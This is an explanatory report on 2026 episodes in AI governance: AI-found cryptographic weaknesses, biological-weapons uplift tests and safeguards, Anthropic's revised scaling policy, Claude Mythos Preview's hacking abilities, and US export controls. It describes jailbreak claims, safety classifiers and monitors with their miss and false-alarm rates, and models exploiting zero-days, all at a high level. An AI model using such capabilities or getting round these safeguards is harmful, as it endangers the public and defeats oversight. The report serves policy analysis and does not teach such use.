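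Eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, endorsed the advice the same day. Matthew Prince, head of Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, wrote that officials had briefed his company and that people should not ignore the warning. He advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves could be at risk, as Ma (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*.

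On 3 December Ollie Whitehouse, the technical chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. He told journalists that it concerned codes in current use and was unrelated to the lattice papers (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He saw no immediate threat and did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery.

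Britain kept its timetable, under which organisations should move their most important systems by the end of 2030. But Whitehouse said those dates "aren't optional", and that doubts about whether quantum computers would ever arrive were no longer an excuse for missing them.

Anthropic and OpenAI identified themselves as the source on 5 December, in a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026). Researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in recent months while testing unreleased models. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. The companies wrote that the weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics and had always existed, posed no immediate threat to the public, and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Both companies would complete their move to those standards in the first half of 2027, instead of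 several years later.

### What remains secret

Neither the companies nor the governments have named the affected codes or published the methods. They also have not said how much computing an attack would take or exactly when each company made its discovery. Whitehouse declined to say whether the attack needs a quantum computer.

The public also does not know how anyone verified the findings. Two companies found weaknesses independently, which is good evidence, but they have not said whether they found the same ones. The NCSC's confirmation also supports the findings, but Whitehouse said his agency learned of the discovery from the Americans through classified channels and did not describe any independent test.

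Experts have tried to work out the rest from the official advice. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects their guesses. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptographic library, inferred from the NSA's list of codes that someone may have found a way to attack common 256-bit elliptic curves with ordinary computers. Bruce Schneier, a well-known security expert, reported that a reliable source had told him that one of these curves, P-256, was broken. He added that cryptographers use "broken" differently from most people, so even if his source is right, the attack may be far from practical.

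If the guess about elliptic curves is correct, it affects what organisations should replace first. The executive order allows an extra year to replace signatures because nobody can forge them without a quantum computer. An attack that ran on ordinary computers would remove that reason. It would also weaken the protection of many websites that combine ML-KEM with an older code, usually an elliptic curve, so that an attacker has to break both. Those websites would depend more heavily on ML-KEM, and Anthropic's lattice paper has slightly reduced confidence in it.

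### Acting without seeing the evidence

The strongest reason to follow the advice is that Shor's work already justified it. Governments had chosen the new codes and set deadlines before either company made its report, so the secret findings have to justify only the extra cost of moving faster. Suppose hurrying added $1 billion to the cost of a migration and would prevent half of a $100 billion loss. By the break-even rule, hurrying would be worthwhile if the chance of that loss were above 2%. An organisation that hurried because of a false alarm would still have protection it was going to need.

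The companies' own behaviour is further evidence. Their claims deserve some suspicion, because an AI developer may gain from a reputation for powerful models, but replacing its own codes years early is expensive. If two American companies found weaknesses within months of each other, a foreign laboratory or intelligence agency could find them too. As the companies wrote, "American labs are not the only research labs".

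There is also a good case for withholding the method. Researchers can set a deadline of a few months for fixing an ordinary software flaw, but replacing a code across the internet takes years, and attackers could use a published method in the meantime. Switching to a new code will not protect messages that spies have already copied, so publishing the method could expose them.

Naming the affected codes would be less dangerous than publishing the method, and while they remain unnamed, an organisation with thousands of systems cannot tell which to replace first. Soghoian fears a rushed upgrade like the one before 2000, when programmers had to correct software that stored years as two digits, but this time without years of planning and testing. Such a rush could take important systems offline. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, responded that people were reading too much into the advice and that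 the migration was a strategic priority, not an emergency.

Critics also complained about mixed messages. On the same day, the NSA described a significant threat in one document and, in another, joined in denying that there was an immediate and widespread threat. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two.

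Under Mosca's inequality, if a military secret must last 25 years, an attack that becomes practical in ten is already a serious threat to it, even though nobody can yet read an ordinary person's bank details. The agencies did not explain this clearly. They also issued their warning two days after the lattice papers without saying whether the two were connected, and the companies did not settle the matter until 5 December.

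NIST added to the confusion on 3 December when it expressed confidence in its post-quantum standards and promised an earlier date for retiring the old codes. But Soghoian points out that NIST's reassurance seems to refer to the published lattice research and does not mention the secret findings.

Bitcoin relies on elliptic-curve signatures, and its owners also could not tell whether the weaknesses affected them. According to The Rupture Brief, the price rose from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700 when the companies issued their statement, then lost the gain by mid-afternoon. That rise of about 3% is modest for bitcoin, and a single day's prices cannot show how much harm the secrecy did.

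Soghoian wants the government to brief cryptographers and let them speak publicly, with NIST rather than the NSA as its main spokesperson. The NSA breaks codes as well as protecting them, and its record gives reasons to both trust and doubt it. In the 1970s it helped strengthen a federal encryption standard against an attack that academics did not publish until about 1990. But documents leaked in 2013 indicated that it had promoted a random-number generator with a hidden weakness. CIRG's review of the lattice papers suggests a middle course, in which independent experts could examine the findings and publish an estimate of the danger without revealing the method.

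### A dispute over further research

The US government may now restrict the research that produced the warning. On 6 December, Reuters cited two people familiar with the matter in reporting that the NSA was considering sweeping limits on AI companies' cryptography work (Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, 2026). *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) adds that researchers might need security clearances, that the NSA might see their findings first, and that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had reportedly paused such work. The NSA disputed reports that it had asked for a pause, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

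In *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*, Geller (2026) reports that large companies and independent experts argue that controls on AI encryption research would harm national security. Anthropic and OpenAI made a similar argument in their joint statement, citing cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

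The NSA has a reasonable interest in keeping a dangerous method from leaking, and an early look at findings would give officials time to prepare. But if the NSA alone decided what to do with them, it could keep a weakness secret for its own spying, as it did with the Windows flaw later used to spread WannaCry. Halting research would carry a larger risk, because organisations could spend years moving to a new code before anyone found out that it was weak. NIST's competition exposed weaknesses in Rainbow and SIKE because anyone could attack them, and AI found the weakness in HAWK before anyone depended on that code.

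## AI developers' thresholds: the case of help with biological weapons

The companies that found the weaknesses in cryptography also test whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon. There is no incident history, because no biological attack carried out with a model's help is publicly known. Developers rely instead on dangerous-capability demonstrations, test results showing that a model can do, or greatly help with, something that could cause severe harm. They also set their own evidentiary thresholds, whereas the FDA sets them for drug companies.

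### Thresholds, tests and safeguards

Leading developers make part of the decision in advance, much as the asteroid groups did, by publishing safety frameworks. A framework sets a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. The developer tests each new model against the threshold and applies those safeguards if the model reaches it. Anthropic published the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI's framework is called the Preparedness Framework.

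Anthropic and OpenAI have similar thresholds for biology. Anthropic's applies to a model that could "significantly assist individuals or groups with basic STEM backgrounds" in obtaining, making or using biological and other weapons of mass destruction. OpenAI rates a model "High" if it could meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm. Both are thresholds for uplift, meaning how much more a person can do with an AI model than with other available tools. Since "significantly" and "meaningfully" are not numbers, each company also has to choose tests that stand in for its threshold and decide which scores are too high.

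Anthropic uses two types of test. A rule-out test is meant to show that a model is safely below the threshold. A low score is reassuring, but a high score leaves open whether the model is dangerous. A rule-in test is meant to show that a model has crossed the threshold. It is harder to run because it usually involves comparing people with and without the model. Most of Anthropic's tests are rule-out tests.

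### Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, which it had not applied to any earlier model. The company applied them because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, though it had not concluded that the model had done so.

Its most direct evidence came from a small trial. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The internet-only group scored 25% on average and the Opus 4 group 63%, each plus or minus 13 percentage points, for an uplift of 2.53 times. Every participant's plan contained critical failures.

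Anthropic had decided that an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable, and that five times or more would add significant risk. The result was below 2.8, but Anthropic judged it too close to be reassuring. That caution was sensible because the groups were so small. If the internet group had averaged 22% instead of 25%, the ratio would have passed 2.8. The five-times threshold was less useful because, with the internet group at 25%, even perfect plans from the Opus 4 group would have given a ratio of only four.

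The other tests gave mixed results.

| Test | Cut-off | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift in writing a plan | 2.8 times or less is acceptable, 5 times or more is not | 2.53 times |
| Two long virology tasks, done by the model itself | Below 50% rules out, above 80% rules in | 83% and 72% |
| Questions about biological weapons | As good as experts on 27 of 33 | Better than experts on 17 of 33 |
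| Virology questions with images | Average expert score of 22.1% | Above it, but so was an earlier model |

Deloitte's specialists also questioned the model for three days. They found substantially more risk at some stages of acquiring a weapon, but also errors in its answers that would have stopped many attackers.

The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate AI models that check what users type and what Claude writes, and block a narrow range of harmful answers. At first they covered only biological weapons. Anthropic also offered rewards to people who found ways around them, and introduced more than 100 security controls to stop thieves from copying the model. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, Anthropic's 2025 report on the decision, acknowledges that the classifiers need a moderate amount of extra computing power and sometimes block legitimate questions. Vetted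 organisations could apply for exemptions.

Anthropic had judged its previous model to be well below the threshold but expected later models to approach or cross it soon. It therefore prepared the safeguards in advance and did not have to delay Opus 4 to build them. Anthropic described the decision as provisional and said it might remove the safeguards if further tests showed that the model was below the threshold.

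### ChatGPT agent

Two months later OpenAI made a similar decision about ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse websites and carry out long tasks. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) states that OpenAI rated the model "High" despite having no "definitive evidence" that it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI's earlier models had already been close to that threshold, and the company reasoned that several small improvements could together take a model past it, even if none looked important alone.

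Outside experts found some of those improvements. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that builds tests for AI developers, gave the agent ten questions that required searching the scientific literature. The agent answered four correctly, while OpenAI's earlier o3 model averaged 1.5. On tasks that did not need such searches, it performed about as well as o3. Seven other specialists thought it would help graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields most. They also found mistakes that could waste months of a semi-experienced person's work.

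OpenAI's safeguards blocked more than Anthropic's narrow classifiers were designed to block. OpenAI trained the agent to refuse all help with weapons and never to give detailed, practical help with "dual-use" biology, research that could serve either medicine or an attack. One automated monitor picks out conversations about biology, and a second checks whether each answer is safe to show. OpenAI can also ban users and, in extreme cases, report them to the police.

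OpenAI tuned these monitors to miss as little dangerous content as possible, which meant more false alarms. On a set of deliberately difficult examples, the second monitor caught 84% of the dangerous content, and about 35% of what it flagged was safe. That second figure could be higher in everyday use, because dangerous requests are rare, or lower, because most harmless questions are easier to recognise. Much of the burden of these false alarms falls on vaccine researchers. OpenAI was building a programme to give vetted researchers fuller answers, though not help with weapons.

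Fortune (2025) quotes an OpenAI employee who thought releasing the agent without such measures would have been "deeply irresponsible". A critical review of the system card, *ChatGPT Agent*, objects that OpenAI's standard for securing its models against theft is so vague that nobody outside the company could disprove a claim to have met it.

### Who has to prove what

OSHA lost the benzene case because it had the burden of showing that a significant risk was more likely than not, and it had not done so. Neither AI company had shown that about its model. Anthropic's policy reversed the burden by requiring stronger safeguards unless the company had determined that a model was far enough below the threshold. A drug manufacturer bears a similar burden once the FDA has raised serious doubts about its product.

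If taken literally, "cannot rule out" could justify almost anything, since nobody can prove that a risk is zero, as the judges in the Pfizer case pointed out. But Anthropic used its tests to distinguish between models. It released the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, which had an uplift of 1.70 times, alongside Opus 4 and kept Sonnet 4 under the ordinary safeguards. The companies also had evidence that their models' abilities were growing.

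The safeguards were also cheap compared with the possible harm. If they cost $50 million a year and halved the risk of a $1 trillion pandemic, they would be worthwhile under the break-even rule as long as the yearly chance of that pandemic was above one in 10,000. Keeping a model off the market would cost far more and would need stronger evidence.

A weakness of this approach is that developers may never remove the safeguards. As models improve, they score high on more rule-out tests, and developers then learn nothing from those tests. OpenAI gave its next major model, GPT-5, the same "High" rating for the same reason, again without definitive evidence. Only a trial with people can settle how much a model helps, but in July 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) listed such a trial for only one of seven developers, Anthropic.

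### Trials with novices

The largest laboratory trial began a month after the release of Opus 4. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including Opus 4 and o3, without the safety classifiers. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete five tasks that stood in for steps in making a virus. Nobody taught them how to do the tasks, and the staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

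Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed all three central tasks, which was the study's main measure. In the task of growing cells, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. People with AI also tended to get further through each task. Using a statistical model that combined all five tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6.

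Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found a much larger effect on work done at a computer. Their 57 participants attempted eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Accuracy was about 5% for novices with only the internet and just over 17% for those with AI, a more than threefold increase. The paper reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds. Novices with AI outscored human experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores.

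This trial is weaker evidence than its headline result suggests. Ten people did all the work on six of the eight problem sets, and some participants already had experience testing or prompting models. About 90% of participants with AI reported no difficulty getting past the models' safeguards, but only 11% used Opus 4, so that figure is a poor measure of how well ASL-3 works.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work. This is a problem for developers because many of their tests are digital. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, notes that o3 beat 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties. Yet novices who could use o3 in the laboratory were no more likely to finish the central tasks than novices without it. Both groups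 of novices rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

### What the laboratory result means for newer models

The laboratory trial does not rule out that AI helped. The researchers had planned for about 19% of the internet group to finish the central tasks, and far fewer did. With so few successes, a trial of this size would have had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The result does make a very large effect unlikely for those models and those users, so the decision on Opus 4 looks more like a false alarm than it did in May 2025, though one that did little harm. But a determined attacker might have more than eight weeks, and might use the models more skilfully than the participants with AI, four in ten of whom never uploaded an image for a model to examine.

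How far the result applies to current models depends on why the novices failed. Newer models could make a large difference if the tested models gave bad advice, but would help only a little if the novices mainly lacked manual skill and experience, which written advice can do little to replace.

Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and a colleague examined this in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (2026), using the participants' notebooks and conversations. They focused on a task in which participants choose materials, a step a computer can help with, before starting any lab work. The original study recorded that 56 of the people with AI requested the right materials. But many also requested wrong ones, and only 29 used both the right materials and the right method. Of those, 12 (41%) succeeded. The models had often given incorrect advice, but Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no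 longer make several of the mistakes.

If all 60 people who requested materials had chosen correctly and then succeeded at the same rate as those who did, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work. Even so, well over half of them failed, and this was only one of the three central tasks. Bad advice explains part of the null result, and lack of practical skill probably explains much of the rest. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) warn against depending on that lack of skill, because they think the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills.

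A trial on mid-2025 models therefore cannot show that a late-2026 model is safe. Better test scores alone cannot show that the newer model is dangerous, since the 2025 models also scored well. Only new laboratory trials can provide the missing evidence, and they take months, during which developers release more models. In November 2026 the AI developer Reflection reported that its laboratory trials were still at an early stage.

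Reflection had run only a small written exercise on its new model, Beam, according to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Novices did somewhat worse with Beam than with Kimi K3, an existing model, but the difference was not statistically significant. Anthropic measured Opus 4 against what people could do with the tools of 2023, which shows how much AI has added in total. Reflection's comparison shows only whether Beam adds anything to what is already available. If every developer used the second method, each model could pass by being only slightly more helpful than the last while the total risk kept growing.

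Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds cover only novices, who may not be the most dangerous users. In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons development, according to Gounder's *Anthropic report* (2026). OpenAI did, however, plan its safeguards for ChatGPT agent with experts in mind as well.

### Anthropic drops its commitment to pause

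Under the early versions of Anthropic's policy, the company would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next threshold. A pause would cost much more than classifiers. Anthropic did not need to pause for Opus 4 because the ASL-3 safeguards were ready.

Anthropic removed that commitment on 24 February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still contains capability thresholds, but it now separates what the company plans to do at each one from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes that it "cannot unilaterally and unconditionally commit" to meeting the industry-wide recommendations. In place of the old commitment, the policy provides for a public safety roadmap and regular risk reports with outside review. By late May the company had revised the policy three more times.

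Firstpost reports that Anthropic blamed stronger competition and the lack of effective regulation. An executive quoted by Semafor said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". In terms of the break-even rule, a company that pauses alone loses a great deal and removes little of the risk if its rivals soon release equally capable models.

Critics replied that Anthropic had made the promise for situations in which keeping it would be hard. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers think the company broke its commitments, and that some now consider any developer's safety promises worthless. He asks why another company should make a commitment that Anthropic could not keep.

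Anthropic's reasoning about pausing alone is plausible, but competition was already intense when it made the promise in 2023. The change also weakens the case for letting developers set their own thresholds. A threshold fixed in advance is useful because it limits what an institution can decide later under pressure. Anthropic changed this one under pressure from competitors, without new evidence that the danger was smaller.

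### What the law now requires

Developers' frameworks are no longer purely voluntary. GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, says in its analysis *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires companies that train the largest models and earn more than $500 million a year to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company sets and tests thresholds for catastrophic risks, including expert-level help with biological weapons, and what safeguards it applies. A company that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. When a company releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how much outsiders were involved in them. The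 state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

SB 53 does not say where a threshold should be or what score crosses it. A company can be penalised for breaking its own framework, but it can weaken the framework if it publishes the change with a justification. Anthropic's February change would have been lawful under that condition.

The EU's AI Act goes further, requiring makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks. A Code of Practice published in July 2025 describes one way to comply. Signing it is voluntary, and Anthropic and OpenAI signed while Meta refused. Signatories must define measurable levels of risk, decide in advance which risks they will accept, and leave a safety margin for the limits of their tests. The margin has much the same effect as "cannot rule out", because a result just below the limit may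 still be unacceptable. Signatories must also normally use independent evaluators and send a report on each model to the European Commission's AI Office.

Under the code, a company may go ahead with a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. This rule resembles the commitment that Anthropic dropped, although each company still writes its own criteria. The Commission can itself examine a model and order a company to restrict or withdraw it. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

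In both 2025 decisions, the developer alone decided whether its model needed the stronger safeguards. Deloitte graded Anthropic's trial and SecureBio tested OpenAI's agent, but neither had any authority over the decision. Anthropic chose the cut-off of 2.8 times and then decided that 2.53 was too close to it. A less cautious company could have reported the same figure as a pass, and SB 53 would not have prevented it. The European Commission could now challenge such a decision, but the Commission would rely largely on tests that the company had designed and run. In 2026, governments took a more direct part in decisions about models' hacking capabilities.

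## Claude Mythos Preview: governments respond to a cyber capability

A model's ability to hack is easier to test than its ability to help with biological weapons, because the model can carry out the whole attack itself on the tester's own computers. In early 2026 Anthropic ran such tests on a new general-purpose model, Claude Mythos Preview. On 7 April Anthropic announced that the model could find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and web browser if a user told it to.

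Anthropic did not release the model to the public. *Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a scheme in which eleven organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, would use it to find and fix flaws in their own systems. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. It expected other developers to reach the same level soon, so withholding the model could give defenders only a head start.

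### What Anthropic published

Standard hacking tests had become too easy for the model, and a model may pass tests based on known flaws by remembering the answers from its training. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic instead had the model search real programs for flaws that nobody had reported. Most of the flaws it discusses are mistakes in how a program handles memory, which can let an attacker crash the program or take control of it. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. The search that produced it and several dozen other findings cost less than $20,000.

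The larger advance was in exploiting flaws. Anthropic's previous best model had turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. When researchers repeated the experiment, Mythos Preview produced 181 working attacks. Anthropic engineers with no security training also asked the model for an attack in the evening and had one by morning. The company had not trained the model specifically to do this. The ability came with general improvements in programming and reasoning, so a developer who didn't test for it could miss it.

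Outsiders could check little of this at first. Over 99% of the flaws were still unpatched, so Anthropic withheld the details. It published hashes of some of its unreleased reports, which will let it prove later that it had them in April, but the hashes do not show that the flaws are serious. To assess severity, Anthropic relied on experts it had hired, who reviewed 198 of the model's reports and gave exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89% of them.

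### Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute

The best independent evidence came from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests frontier models. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. Each exercise tests a single skill, so AISI also tested the model on a simulated company network. Taking full control of the network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32, which it did in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model averaged 16.

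AISI had made the network easier to attack than many real ones. It had no active defenders and lacked some common security tools, and the model started with access to it and faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once inside, but that the test did not show how the model would do against a well-defended one.

A month later AISI tested a newer version of the same model, which took over the company network in six of ten attempts. It also completed a second simulation, which no model had solved before, in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the first simulation in three of ten. With so few attempts, these rates are rough. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* also estimates the growth in the length of hacking tasks that models can do reliably. In November 2025 AISI estimated that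 this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 every 4.7 months. Both new models then exceeded the faster trend, though AISI had only six tasks long enough to test them properly.

### The sceptics' case

Some security specialists thought Anthropic had exaggerated. AISLE, a startup, reported that some small open models, which anyone can download, could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. If attackers could do the same with these models, withholding Mythos Preview would provide very little protection.

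The maintainers of curl, a widely used and heavily checked data-transfer tool, tried the model on their code. It found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model was better at finding problems than the AI tools the project had already used. Other sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 scored similarly on many tests, and that no catastrophe followed that model's release.

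*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, answers these points by distinguishing the skill of finding a flaw from that of turning it into an attack. On about fifteen tests that mostly measure skill at turning flaws into attacks, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some comparisons that made the two models look equal had used an early version of Mythos Preview, and others had used tests on which both scored close to the maximum.

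Epoch AI agrees with much of what the sceptics say about finding flaws. In May, 21 large organisations recorded more than three and a half times as many serious flaws as their 2025 average. This is weaker evidence for the model than it looks, because Project Glasswing had also paid for an enormous amount of searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. Mythos Preview had clearer advantages in raising fewer false alarms and judging which flaws mattered.

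AISLE's result is weaker than it appears, because recognising a flaw that someone else has located is easier than finding it in a large program. Curl was also an unusually hard test, since other tools had already removed the easy flaws. The sceptics were probably right that attackers could already find flaws with models on public sale. They had a weaker answer to the evidence about exploiting flaws, which is what makes the flaws dangerous.

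### A warning to the banks

American officials acted without waiting for independent tests. On the day of Anthropic's announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of the largest American banks to a meeting at the Treasury, including those of Bank of America, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Wells Fargo. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) reports that the two officials wanted to make sure the banks knew about the risk and were taking precautions. JPMorgan's chief executive could not attend, but his bank already had access to the model.

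Anthropic published no examples of an attack on a bank. The closest was a browser flaw that could let a hostile website read data from another site, such as the victim's bank. But a briefing takes a few hours of executives' time, so even a small chance of preventing a successful attack on a major bank would justify it.

Other authorities soon followed. The Bank of Canada discussed the model with Canada's main banks on 10 April, and the Bank of England planned to meet the heads of British banks and insurers. Britain's cyber agency, the NCSC, published advice on using AI models to find flaws. AISI recommended ordinary precautions, similar to those against Volt Typhoon, that were worth taking whether or not Anthropic was right about the model.

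Private briefings can take little effort, but small banks that use the same software do not hear the warning, and outsiders cannot tell whether officials offered information or made demands. *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*, an article on the Yale law journal blog Notice & Comment, uses the April meeting to argue that such gatherings should have formal procedures.

Kevin Hassett, the White House's chief economic adviser, suggested that the government had also influenced Anthropic's decision. He told Fox News that the company had agreed to hold back the model "until our officials have figured everything out".

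### The executive order of 2 June

The White House then prepared an executive order on testing such models. Some officials had publicly compared the system they wanted to an "FDA for AI", but even the May draft was voluntary and ruled out licensing. President Trump was due to sign it on 21 May before invited AI executives. He called off the ceremony after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks lobbied against the order overnight (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). Sacks reportedly dismissed the draft as something "doomers" wanted. Trump said he did not want to obstruct America's lead over China.

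He signed a nearly identical order on 2 June. The main change was that the government would get up to 30 days with a model before its release to other outside partners, instead of up to 90. The full text, in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets out a process with four steps:

1. Within 60 days, the NSA and other agencies develop classified tests of hacking ability and set a threshold for calling a model a "covered frontier model".
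2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building meets the threshold. The NSA's director decides, after consulting other officials, including the head of CISA.
3. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it gives the model to other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who use the model to protect critical infrastructure.

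The order expressly does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Developers can therefore skip the second, third and fourth steps. They cannot opt out of the first, because the NSA has to develop its tests whether or not they cooperate (Breaking Defense, 2026).

The order also required the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse for software flaws within 30 days, working with the NSA, CISA, AI companies and infrastructure operators. The clearinghouse would prevent organisations from duplicating each other's searches, confirm which flaws are real and decide which patches should come first. It addressed a shortage of people to check and repair flaws, which had become easy to find. Project Glasswing's first partners, about 50 organisations, had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by the time of the order, according to Anthropic's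 *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic added about 150 more organisations on the day of the order. Eight days later CISA, which the order had required to issue new directives, gave federal agencies three days to fix the most dangerous flaws.

A clearinghouse that collects unpatched flaws also revives the NSA's conflict of interest over zero-days, and the order does not mention the Vulnerabilities Equities Process.

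Critics attacked the order from both sides. Senator Bernie Sanders said it was voluntary and did "almost nothing to protect Americans". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, thought it was not really voluntary and that officials could use it to extend their control over AI, including its content. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) stressed that the NSA, an intelligence agency, would make the final decision on a model, rather than a civilian body such as NIST. The NSA has the expertise but is less used to explaining its decisions in public.

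### Export controls ten days later

Thierer's doubts about voluntary oversight soon looked justified. On 9 June Anthropic released Mythos 5, a slightly stronger successor for selected users, and Fable 5, a version with more safeguards for the public. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic now needed a licence to give any foreigner access to either model, even inside the United States. The rule covered Anthropic's foreign employees, and the company responded by cutting off every customer.

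An official quoted in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) said that another company had claimed it could jailbreak Mythos, or get around its safeguards. The administration had asked Anthropic to pause the release, but Anthropic refused. A source quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits tied to suspected Chinese access* (2026) gave a second reason, a suspicion that a group linked to China had used Mythos 5.

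Anthropic replied that the weakness was narrow, that other companies' models shared it, and that the government had not sent detailed evidence in writing. The government published neither its directive nor its evidence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* concludes that the likely legal basis was a 2018 export law, which lets officials privately tell a company that it needs a licence. Officials had often used that power to stop chip sales to particular Chinese buyers, but never so broadly. The law firm Greenberg Traurig also describes the June directive as the first known use of its kind.

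In late June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on procedures for future models and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls. Meanwhile, OpenAI had limited its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request.

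A claimed jailbreak is a reasonable ground for a short pause. Fable 5 had much the same abilities as Mythos 5, so the public's protection depended on Fable 5's safeguards, and a pause gave officials time to test them. Anthropic could also restore the service quickly if the alarm proved false. But it would have been less disruptive to restrict the models to American defenders from the start, as officials did two weeks later. The blanket rule cut off defenders along with possible attackers, and parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5.

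The episode also made early access less voluntary, because developers had a strong reason to offer it once the government had shown that it could in effect switch off a model overnight. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that Anthropic promised to give federal authorities its future frontier models for testing before release. Anthropic also proposed a common scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks, which would let officials set a threshold before the next dispute.

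### An unpublished framework

The agencies finished the voluntary framework in August and reviewed it with leading AI companies at the White House on 4 August, but the administration decided not to publish it. Most of what outsiders know about its contents comes from people who attended the briefings. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), the framework covers closed models that are among the most advanced and pose a risk to national security, but does not clearly define either condition. The government must keep any model it is reviewing in a high-security environment, limit which employees can use it and log their access. Officials asked companies to submit models close to their final form, which makes sense because the two versions of Mythos Preview that AISI tested had performed quite differently.

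The framework excludes open models. This limits its value, because nobody can recall an open model that thousands of people have downloaded, whereas a developer can withdraw a closed one, as Anthropic did in June. But a voluntary American scheme could do little about Chinese developers, who make the best open models.

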